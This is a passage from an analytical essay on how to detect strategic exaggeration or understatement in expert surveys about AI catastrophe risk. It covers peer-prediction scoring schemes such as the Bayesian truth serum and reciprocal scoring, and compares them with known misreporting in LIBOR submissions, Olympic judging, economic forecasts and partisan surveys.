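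When nobody can score the answers, an organiser can't pay people for accuracy but can pay them according to how their answers compare with other people's, as Bayesian truth serum and reciprocal scoring do. In a 2023 experiment, the ESPAI team offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000, and Grace and colleagues report that the offer substantially raised the response rate. Since the $50 didn't depend on the answers, the experiment couldn't have shown whether money makes people more honest.

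The 2022 survey came closer to varying the audience. According to AI Impacts, Katja Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI catastrophe. The logos made no clear difference to response rates. Grace was trying to get more replies and doesn't present this as a careful experiment. She compared how many people responded rather than what they said.

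### How many people an experiment would need

Researchers usually design an experiment so that chance alone produces a positive result 5% of the time, while a real effect of a chosen size shows up 80% of the time. Each group then needs about 15.7 × *s*²/*d*² people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the difference in means the experiment should detect. ESPAI's standard deviation is 23 points, so each group needs about 8,300/*d*² people. That is about 330 people to detect a difference of 5 points and about 2,080 to detect a difference of 2 points.

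The contamination share that corresponds to a detectable difference is that difference divided by the average size of a lie. The table shows this share for exaggerators who add 80 points, for example by reporting 90% instead of 10%, and for those who report 20% instead of 5%. The calculation assumes that all of them exaggerate in one group and none do in the other.

| People per group | Comparable to | Detectable difference | Share, if each adds 80 points | Share, if each adds 15 points |
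|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A panel of 22 | 27 points | 34% | More than everyone |
| 330 | – | 5 points | 6.3% | 33% |
| 660 | ESPAI 2023, general wording | 3.5 points | 4.4% | 24% |
| 1,320 | ESPAI 2023, all three wordings | 2.5 points | 3.1% | 17% |
| 2,080 | – | 2 points | 2.5% | 13% |

The two groups of 2,080 would total about 4,150 people, about 50% more than answered any part of ESPAI in 2023. A survey that large is possible, since AI Impacts mentions one by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, or about 4,250 people, though only 4% of those invited took part. An experiment is least likely to detect exaggeration in small panels, where exaggeration has the most effect on the average.

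Counting extreme answers would require fewer respondents than comparing means if the exaggerators give extreme answers. Suppose 3% of people in the anonymous group give a probability above 80%, and naming respondents raises this share to 5.5%. About 1,000 people per group would be enough to detect the change, half as many as a comparison of means would need for the same 2.5% of exaggerators. But the count would miss anyone who raised their answer from 5% to 60%. The researchers should choose the cut-off before they see the data, because trying several would make a false alarm more likely.

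Understatement is far harder to detect in the mean. If 2.5% of respondents believed the probability was 10% but reported 0%, the mean would fall by only 0.25 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 133,000 people per group. Counting the people who answered 0% would require far fewer. If their share rose from 5% to 7.5%, about 1,470 people per group would be enough to detect the change. The researchers would need to check both ends of the scale anyway, because a slowdown campaigner who overstates and an executive who understates can partly cancel out in the mean.

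A baseline question could reduce the number of participants needed. The organiser could ask everyone about the long-run impact of AI under the same conditions, assign the groups, and then ask about extinction. Each person's first answer would help to predict the second, so ordinary disagreement would obscure less of the effect. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 1,060 people per group would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. However, people who try to stay consistent with their first answer would exaggerate less on the second, which would hide part of the effect.

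No published experiment appears to have randomly varied anonymity, or the announced use of the results, in a survey about AI catastrophe. If AI Impacts had run one on the general wording in 2023 and both halves of the sample had given the same mean, extreme exaggeration by well over 4% of respondents would have been unlikely. But the experiment would probably have missed a tenth of respondents saying 20% while believing 5%.

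## Scoring answers against other people's answers

An organiser who can't wait for the outcome can still compare each answer with everyone else's, which arrive within weeks. Economists call payment schemes based on these comparisons peer prediction. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match, but someone who knows more can earn less by answering truthfully. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so someone who knows the answer is more likely to be paid for saying Florida.

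### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent picks one of several answers and predicts what share of respondents will pick each one. She scores higher if her answer is more common than respondents predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion usually predict a higher share for it than those who don't. Someone who holds an opinion should therefore expect the average prediction for it to be too low.

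If she gives answer *k*, her score is

ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *α* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer *k*, *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y*ⱼ is her own prediction for answer *j*. The first term is her information score. The second is her prediction score, which is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the weight *α*.

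Suppose a large survey asks whether the chance of AI-caused extinction is at least 10%. Every respondent starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of researchers privately believe "yes". Those who believe "yes" themselves then consider the 60% case three times as likely as the other, and predict that 50% will say "yes". Those who believe "no" consider the 20% case twice as likely, and predict 33%. If everyone answers honestly and the true share is 60%, the scores with *α* = 1 are:

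| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave the answer | 60% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| Information score | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Total | +0.32 | −0.49 |

If the true share is 20% instead, the information score is −0.59 for "yes" and +0.24 for "no". A respondent doesn't know which case she is in, so she weights the two by how likely she thinks each is. If she believes "no", she expects an information score of 0.05 from answering honestly and −0.28 from lying. If she believes "yes", she expects 0.11 from answering honestly and −0.19 from lying. Honesty is an equilibrium because it gives each respondent the highest expected score as long as everyone else is honest.

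The serum works on categorical answers, so an organiser who wanted exact probabilities would have to ask about many thresholds. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) considers asking 100 yes-or-no questions about the chance of an AI crisis under a related scheme, and calls this impractical and tiring.

Published surveys also weaken the incentive to answer honestly. An appendix to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec found honesty loses its advantage when people already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. In the latest ESPAI, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If everyone expected 51% again and was right, both answers would have an information score of zero, so respondents would lose no points by lying.

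### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring handles numerical forecasts more easily. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records on questions whose outcomes are known.
2. She divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
3. Each forecaster researches the question, discusses it with teammates and submits a number.
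4. The organiser calculates each team's median.
5. She pays each forecaster more the closer their number is to the *other* team's median.

A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and accurate should normally predict their answers by making her own best estimate. In the formal model, she wants to be close to both the truth and the average forecast, so her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. If the others are honest, she expects them on average to say what she believes, so she reports her belief.

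But forecasters can also agree on a bad answer. Karger and his co-authors imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because no forecaster would gain by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect to reach the same answer by doing it too, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

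The first of the paper's two studies tested the method on questions with known outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants (after exclusions) forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions:

- 423 people competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy, which the researchers told them they would measure with a Brier score.
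- 428 people competed for the same prizes, but the researchers compared their forecasts with those of a panel of superforecasters.
- 433 people heard that five of them would win $100 by lottery, whatever they forecast.

The researchers measured each person's error relative to the lottery group's, so lower numbers mean greater accuracy. The median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also covered people's stated uncertainty, outcome scoring did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

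This is good evidence that people work harder when they expect a comparison with skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence for the full procedure, because participants predicted the answers of a separate elite panel. Lehmann points out that they may have trusted that panel far more than themselves, which would strengthen the incentive to be accurate. The instructions also told them that accuracy was the best way to win. In addition, the questions covered topics such as the temperature in Sydney, which few people have a political reason to misstate.

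The second study used two real teams, with 22 experienced forecasters in all. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change that number. Nobody could observe what each policy would have done, so the researchers paid an accuracy bonus based on the other team's medians. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83.

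The forecasters agreed with one another but underestimated total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had passed 316,000 by late September. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the experiment, suggests another reason not to put too much weight on agreement, which is that forecasters may match one another because they looked for the best published paper on a question, found the same one and repeated its results.

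Nineteen of the forecasters also completed an anonymous questionnaire. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average, and all seven had used their own team's median to estimate the other team's. Four thought the other team might be biased. More than a third of the respondents therefore sometimes adjusted their numbers to suit the scoring rule, even though they had no cause to promote.

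### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes one that uses its last forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 1%, it will collect 100 forecasts on average.

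The organiser pays each forecaster for moving the market towards the final number, but pays the last few a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so her forecast should reflect more information than any earlier one. Suppose the market stands at 5% and a forecaster moves it to 10%. On the logarithmic scale the designers use, she earns about 0.036 if the market closes at 12% and loses about 0.017 if it closes at 5%. If everyone repeats 5%, nobody earns anything from the scoring rule.

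The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters share the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and each have independent evidence about the outcome. AI researchers who have read the same papers have little independent evidence. The last few forecasters also receive a flat fee, so they have no financial reason not to distort their forecasts to help a cause, and the last of them sets the closing number. A campaigner can't be sure she will be last, but she may think the chance is worth taking.

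### Paying someone who wants to persuade

These schemes are designed for people who care only about the payment. Lehmann states this assumption explicitly and notes that an adviser who also cares about the resulting decision needs different incentives. A researcher who thinks her answer could help save humanity, or protect a valuable industry from bad regulation, also cares about the decision.

The payment only has to outweigh what her single answer can do for her cause, though, not the value of the whole cause. In the truth serum example, a respondent who believes "no" loses 0.33 points on average by saying "yes". Suppose she would pay $100 to raise the published share of "yes" answers by one percentage point. In a survey of 1,321 people, her lie is worth $7.57 to her, so the organiser has to pay about $23 per point of score to make honesty more attractive. In the example, that would change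 a respondent's fee by less than $20 in either direction, which is small enough to apply to ESPAI's flat $50 fee. In a panel of 22, the lie is worth $455, and the organiser would have to pay about $1,400 per point of score. All these figures are a hundred times larger for someone who would pay $10,000 for the same one-point rise in the published share.

Experiments have tested the serum against modest incentives to misreport. Weaver and Prelec (2013), whose work Lehmann reviews, asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying people a small amount for each name they claimed to recognise led them to claim more invented names, but almost all of that effect disappeared when the researchers also told them that honesty would maximise their score. In another experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical,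 and 47% when they were given the honesty instruction. People who had to give up the money donated 44%.

Barrage and Lee (2010) found a smaller effect. When students voted on donating to a public good, 40% voted yes if the donation was real and 81% if it was hypothetical. The serum lowered the hypothetical yes vote to 66%, closing a little over a third of the gap.

Most of these participants never learned how the formula worked. The researchers just told them that honest answers would score best, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This method is effective, but what participants are told is true only if everyone else is honest and the serum's other assumptions hold. Many AI researchers could look up the formula and discover these conditions. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too limited to recommend using them.

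Reciprocal scoring has a different weakness, which appears when we add a persuasion motive to the model in which forecasters care about both the truth and the average forecast. Suppose everyone in a large group believes the probability of catastrophe is 5%, and half of them are campaigners, who also gain from every point they add to their forecast. The campaigners would report 25% if there were no prize, and everyone knows all of this.

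| Weight of the prize relative to the truth | Others say | Campaigners say | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Equal | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Nine times as large | 14% | 16% | 15% |

A larger prize leads the campaigners to lower their forecasts, but everyone else raises theirs by the same amount because they expect the campaigners to exaggerate. The average stays the same, and the forecasts end up so close together that an outsider might take them for a consensus. If nobody expected exaggeration, the largest prize in the table would reduce the average to 6%.

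Scoring against the median, as Karger and his co-authors did in their second study, is a good defence if campaigners are a minority, because the median forecaster then has no cause to promote. In this example, the other forecasters would still report 5%, and the largest prize would lower the campaigners' answers to 7%. If campaigners were the majority, the median answer would be one of theirs.

### Groups that coordinate

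A coordinated group can do even better, because it can make its exaggerated answer score higher than the honest one. Suppose that, as in one case of the truth serum example, only 20% of researchers believe "yes", but another 25% who believe "no" agree to say "yes" and correctly predict that 45% of all respondents will say it. Everyone else predicts what they did before. "Yes" is now more common than respondents predicted, so it gets an information score of +0.14, while honest respondents who say "no" get −0.09. In this example, the group succeeds once it includes more than about 17% of respondents.

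The story of Anna, Bob and Charlie has the same problem. Bob and Charlie stay honest because they know Anna is diligent and won't settle for an easier answer. But if they knew she would say 50% whatever the evidence, they could win the prize only by saying 50% too.

With enough practice, people do find ways to earn more by reporting falsely. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while a control group with fixed pay was more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy because players saw their potential earnings and could learn from round to round.

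A one-off survey gives people no such practice, and an organiser can make collusion harder. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team, monitoring how forecasters reason, and scoring people against several teams or against randomly chosen individuals. These measures would stop two friends from agreeing on a number by phone, but they would be less effective against a movement whose members already know from public debate which number helps their cause.

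### Shared errors and opposing camps

Scoring forecasters against each other's answers can reward shared errors, even when no one has an agenda. Astral Codex Ten notes that if a tournament contains many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict the poor answer and everyone will converge on it. Similarly, a forecaster who has read an obscure report that would change her estimate has an incentive to use it only if she expects the other team to know about it.

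Karger and his co-authors recommend large teams for this reason. If each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, a team of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time, but a team of 11, about the size in their study, will miss it 31% of the time. For AI, some of the most relevant evidence may be inside a few companies, where a team of any size would miss it.

As a more direct remedy, Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking experts for their own answer and for the answers that less informed people would give. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine can usually predict that others will say Florida. An organiser can reward her for both the answer and the prediction without forcing her to hide what she knows. The method requires better-informed people to understand what the less informed think, and some agreement about who is better informed. The two sides in the dispute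 over AI risk may lack that agreement, since each may think it understands the other's mistake.

That dispute also strains the assumption of a common prior, which most of these schemes need and which means that people with the same evidence would hold the same beliefs. Suppose a sceptic expects 40% of respondents to say "yes" to the 10% question, but thinks the average prediction will be only 25% because his colleagues underestimate how worried the field is. By his estimates, "yes" has an information score of +0.47 and "no" has −0.22. He therefore expects to score higher by giving the answer he doesn't believe, even if he doesn't want to persuade anyone.

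Reciprocal scoring would also distort answers if the two teams came from opposing camps. In the 22-person debate that Karger described, a sceptic who believed the probability was 0.1% would have had to answer near 25% to do well if his payment had depended on the concerned group's median. Mixing the camps within each team avoids this, but the median then depends on how many people the organiser recruits from each camp.

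There are still reasons to try reciprocal scoring on catastrophic risks. Karger and colleagues argued in their 2022 paper on existential risk that even modest improvements in forecasts over one to five years could save enough lives to justify the effort. Lehmann also cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. Both arguments support using reciprocal scoring to make forecasters work harder, but they provide little evidence about whether it restrains someone who wants to influence policy.

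### Predictions about others as an unpaid check

An organiser can also ask people to predict one another's answers without offering payment. The organiser would ask the usual question about extinction and then ask, for example, what share of respondents will say 10% or more. Unlike the first question, the second has a true answer, and the published results show who predicted well.

Researchers already use such predictions to find informed minorities. MIT's research page *Bayesian truth serum* describes them as a measure of "meta-knowledge", or knowledge of what other people know. In a 2017 paper, Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected others to agree. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, so "no" was more common than predicted. Choosing the surprisingly common answer therefore gave the right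 result.

The same rule would be risky for questions about AI catastrophe, because campaigners could make their answer look surprisingly common by giving it and predicting that few others would. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021), which also uses predictions about others to pool answers, at first assumes that respondents are truthful, then adds payments to encourage truthfulness.

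The predictions may be more useful for detecting false answers. Someone who lies about her own view may still be honest about what she expects from others. In the truth serum example, people who believed "yes" predicted 50% and people who believed "no" predicted 33%. If the people who *said* "yes" predicted only 47% on average, that would be consistent with about 18% of them actually believing "no".

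To draw that conclusion, the organiser would need to know what honest people on each side predict, and she can't learn that from the same answers. She could estimate it from a randomly chosen group with less reason to misreport, such as people who know that she won't publish their answers. A careful liar could still adjust both their own probability and their prediction of other people's answers. But most campaigners have little to gain from misstating the prediction, and the organiser could use an ordinary proper scoring rule to pay for accurate ones. Some data of this kind already exist, because participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted one another's forecasts of AI risk.

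## Misreporting measured in fields where motives are known

An anonymous respondent's reasons for putting the chance of extinction at 60% are hidden, but in some other fields outsiders can see what a person stood to gain from a false report and can check the report against other evidence. A skating judge's nationality, an economist's employer and a voter's party are easy to find, and investigators have read the messages in which bank traders asked colleagues for false interest rates.

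### Banks that reported their own borrowing costs

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and it set the payments on a great many loans and financial contracts. Every London business day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the submissions and published the average of the rest. The euro equivalent, Euribor, worked similarly but dropped only 15% at each end.

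A bank in trouble could submit a low LIBOR rate to look healthy. A bank whose contracts depended on LIBOR could also profit by pushing it up or down. In September 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that it would make or lose €68 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) the rates moved. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal* reproduces emails in which a trader asks for the three-month rate to be as high as possible. The submitter offers 5.37% and the trader settles for 5.36%. In 2012, the authorities fined Barclays $450 million for trying to move LIBOR in both directions over at least four years.

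In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) calculated how far a few banks could have moved the published rates. For each of 1,895 days between 2005 and 2012, they raised the lowest actual submission to match the highest and recalculated the rate. They then repeated this with the lowest two and the lowest three.

| Three-month rate | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks | Three banks, if the organisers had used the median |
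|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 | More than 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

A single bank could still move the rate despite trimming, though many people believed this was impossible. On 29 June 2012, if the lowest of the seven banks on the Australian panel had matched the highest, a submission of 4.03% would have replaced one of 3.99% in the average, raising the published rate by 0.8 basis points. At €68 million per basis point, that increase would have been worth about €54 million.

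Using the median would have halved the effect of three colluding banks on Euribor and cut it by about a quarter for the US dollar rate. On the Australian panel, where three banks made up about 40% of the members, the median did worst of the rules tested and the untrimmed mean did best. The median is a poor defence for a small panel in which several members might collude.

False submissions could also move the rate more when the other banks disagreed. Before July 2007, three banks could move the US dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points. During the financial crisis that followed, they could move it by 2.15 basis points, because the submissions were much further apart. Answers about extinction from AI are even more spread out, relative to their average.

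These figures show what banks could have done, but finding out what they did was harder. In May 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the submissions with the price of insurance against each bank's default, and suggested that some banks were understating their borrowing costs. *Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) compared LIBOR with other short-term interest rates, examined individual banks' submissions, and checked whether the banks that were more expensive to insure reported higher borrowing costs. Some patterns looked odd, but the paper found no clear evidence of manipulation.

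Snider and Youle (2010) used a more specific test. Once a submission is low enough for the organisers to drop it, lowering it further can't move the average but makes the lie more conspicuous. A bank that wants a lower rate should therefore stop near the cut-off, and they found submissions bunched near the cut-offs. This is better evidence than a low submission alone, because it follows from a particular motive, but it doesn't identify which bank lied on which day.

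Eisl and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove manipulation from the submissions alone. The highest and lowest submissions for the US dollar rate were 12 basis points apart on average, whereas the trader at Barclays had haggled over a single basis point. Most banks' submissions fell in the middle half only about half the time, and a bank could easily be among the lowest one day and among the highest the next. Euribor submissions also varied widely, even though every bank was estimating the same rate for a hypothetical "prime bank".

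Prosecutors relied on emails and phone calls instead, but the statistics may have helped start the investigations. Competition Policy International's *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* notes that the investigations followed the newspaper articles and an early version of the Abrantes-Metz paper.

### Judges who score their compatriots

Several figure skating judges score the same performance, so an analyst can compare the mark from a judge of the skater's own country with the other judges' marks. BuzzFeed News (2018) found that judges gave skaters from their own country an extra 3.4 points on average at 17 major competitions between October 2016 and December 2017. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the average was 3.9 points over 250 performances. In a simple average of nine judges, 3.4 extra points from one judge would raise the skater's score by about 0.4.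 That is rarely enough to change a result, but BuzzFeed News found at least two cases at the Olympics where national preference may have affected the final standings.

Ski jumping judges favour their compatriots too. The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) reports a bias of at least 0.3 style points, which could change almost a fifth of final rankings.

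A figure skating judge may sincerely favour her compatriots because she knows their work better or prefers the style that coaches teach in her country. Such preferences can't easily explain why she would favour skaters from another country whose judge favours hers. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that figure skating judges appeared to trade votes in this way and to form blocs. Ski jumping judges did the opposite, marking athletes down to offset generous scores from judges of the athletes' own country.

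Zitzewitz also found that biased judges were more likely to be selected for the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations chose the judges, but less likely in ski jumping, where a central body chose them. A panel of AI experts could have a similar problem if companies or campaign groups nominated its members.

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. A judge who had sold her vote could no longer prove she had delivered it, which should have made such deals harder. But the change also kept reporters and fans from seeing which judges were biased.

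The public still knew which countries had a judge on each panel, so in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz measured how much better skaters did when a judge was a compatriot. This advantage, which includes both the compatriot's own generosity and any votes she obtained from other judges, grew slightly after the reforms. The union had changed other parts of the scoring system at the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but it clearly didn't stop the favoritism.

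Naming the judges didn't eliminate the bias either. The union ended anonymity in 2016, two years after a disputed result at the Sochi Olympics, as Eurosport's *Despite reforms, figure skating battles scoring flaws* recounts. The BuzzFeed News figures all date from after that change. They measure bias in individual judges' marks, while Zitzewitz measured the effect on the skater's overall score, so comparing the two wouldn't show whether the bias had grown or shrunk.

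### Economists who want attention

Economists who forecast growth or unemployment find out within a year or so how wrong they were. They may still report forecasts they don't believe, because their employers don't always reward accuracy.

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) model a market with two kinds of customer. Regular customers follow each forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional customers go to whoever did best the previous year.

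Suppose 40 economists all agree that next year's growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. The most accurate forecasters will share $1 million in business from occasional customers. If all 40 forecast 2%, they always tie, and each gets $25,000. An economist who switches to 3% has a one in four chance of winning the whole million, so she expects $250,000. Others will switch too, until 20 economists forecast 2%, ten forecast 1% and ten forecast 3%. Each then expects $25,000, and nobody can gain by switching.

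Suppose 40 economists all expect 2% growth, but some publish higher or lower forecasts to stand out. Newspaper readers would think the economists disagree, but the pooled estimate would still be accurate to their beliefs if the forecasts averaged 2%. Estimates of AI catastrophe might not balance out this way, because a low consensus leaves more room to stand out above it than below.

Laster and his co-authors tested the model against 20 years of forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of professional forecasters. The economists who had the most to gain from publicity made the forecasts furthest from the consensus. Those at banks and industrial corporations, which presumably care more about accuracy, stayed closest to it. Laster and his co-authors also note that the consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster. An economist who wanted only to be accurate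 could therefore usually have copied it.

This is fairly good evidence that incentives matter, but it doesn't prove that anyone misreported. Economists were not randomly assigned to employers, so independent forecasting firms may attract people who sincerely trust their own judgment more than the consensus.

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied two decades of year-end forecasts from *Business Week* and found that forecasters gave more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. According to *The University of Chicago Magazine*, Lamont had worked at a forecasting firm and believed that forecasters got paid for their reputation. An unusual forecast can bring publicity, and an established economist can probably survive more mistakes than a beginner.

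Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He suggests that a difference in how the two surveys worked could account for both findings. The most obvious candidate is anonymity, since the Philadelphia survey identifies its forecasters only by number, while *Business Week* printed their names. If that is the explanation, experienced economists gave radical forecasts only when the public could see who had made them.

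### Voters paid for correct answers

American voters often disagree along party lines about facts that anyone can look up, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Some may simply be cheering for their side. Researchers can test for such answers, called expressive reports, by paying people to answer correctly.

Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, randomly offered some participants small payments for correct answers. The payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, offered a dollar or two for correct answers about the economy, which removed roughly half of the partisan bias.

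Payments can halve a partisan gap even when far fewer than half of the respondents were insincere. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats say that unemployment rose under a Democratic president. If the contamination share is 7.5% in each party and payments cause those people to change their answers, the figures become 52.5% and 37.5%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 15.

Besides discouraging cheering, payments give people a reason to think harder. They may also lead someone who has no idea to switch from the answer that flatters her party to the one she expects the researchers to consider correct. The large effect of paying for "don't know" responses suggests that many partisans had no firm belief to misreport.

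Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. They reported the results in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Answering correctly required no political knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Most of the 15% had probably recognised the photographs from the news and wanted to support Trump.

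Other studies have found very little insincerity. Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, examined the rumours that Obama is a Muslim and that US officials knew about the 11 September 2001 attacks in advance. He tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers, and hardly any of them changed what people said. Graham and Yair (2024), in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, came to a similar conclusion about Republicans who say that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election.

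These results may not conflict. Few voters have a firm view about what happened to unemployment ten years ago, so they have little reason not to give the answer that suits their party. People who endorse a well-known rumour have often heard it many times and may believe it. Bullock and Lenz conclude in their review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) that partisan gaps often don't come from sincere and considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to determine what does cause them.

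It's hard to say which group AI researchers resemble more. Those who have argued about catastrophe for years probably believe what they say, like the people in Berinsky's study. But most respondents to the 2023 ESPAI hadn't thought a great deal about the subject, and people without a settled number may find it easier to pick one that expresses an attitude.

### What carries over to forecasts of extinction

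In each of these fields, researchers had something to compare the reports with. Surveys about AI catastrophe have only partial substitutes.

| Field | What researchers compared the reports with | Nearest substitute for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Other interest rates, and traders' messages | Messages that urge people to give false answers |
| Judging | Other judges' marks for the same performance | Other respondents, who may sincerely disagree |
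| Economic forecasts | Actual growth and unemployment, and the same forecasters' earlier predictions | Repeated answers from the same people |
| Partisan beliefs | Official statistics and photographs | None for extinction itself |

Without an outcome or a benchmark, an analyst faces the identification problem described earlier. The sizes of the effects don't carry over either. A trader could make millions from a small lie, while a voter gained at most some satisfaction. Anonymous AI researchers are closer to the voter, but some have careers or causes that depend on how the public sees the risk. Using the 15% from the photograph study as the contamination share in an AI survey would be no better than guessing.

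The research designs are more useful. Zitzewitz compared panels with and without a compatriot, and a survey organiser could do something similar by following the same researchers as their interests change. Suppose several leave universities for AI companies, and their average estimate falls from 20% to 10% while the estimates of those who stay don't change. Their new interests would plausibly explain the drop, but they might also have seen safety work inside the companies that reassured them, or they might have moved because they were already becoming less worried. Anonymous surveys can allow this comparison if the organiser gives each respondent a permanent number, as the Philadelphia survey does.

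The LIBOR case also suggests that written requests to misreport would be convincing evidence of coordination. If a campaign group emailed its members asking them to answer 90% whatever they believed, the email would be much stronger evidence than a cluster of answers at 90%, even if it didn't show how many members had complied.

Anonymity can reduce misreporting because people can't use anonymous reports to signal anything about themselves, but it can also increase misreporting because no one can hold them accountable. It may have made established economists less inclined to give radical forecasts. In figure skating, it protected biased judges from criticism, and the advantage skaters got from having a judge from their own country grew slightly. Both effects could occur in the same AI survey.

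If the average rose when an organiser stopped publishing names, she couldn't tell from the average alone whether the answers had become more or less honest. She could learn more by checking whose answers rose. An increase mainly among employees of AI companies would suggest that they had been understating the risk in public, while an increase mainly among people who campaign for a slowdown would make anonymous exaggeration a more likely explanation.

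## What AI surveys and tournaments show about inflated and deflated answers

The evidence about strategic answers in AI surveys is indirect. No investigator has found messages asking AI researchers for false probabilities, like the messages prosecutors found in which LIBOR traders asked for false rates. The most useful evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the same people answered some questions that the organisers could score and others that no one will ever be able to score.

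### A tournament with scored and unscored questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated with people of their own type, and later joined mixed groups before forecasting again.

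The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those years. It couldn't do the same for questions about 2100. Instead, it tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

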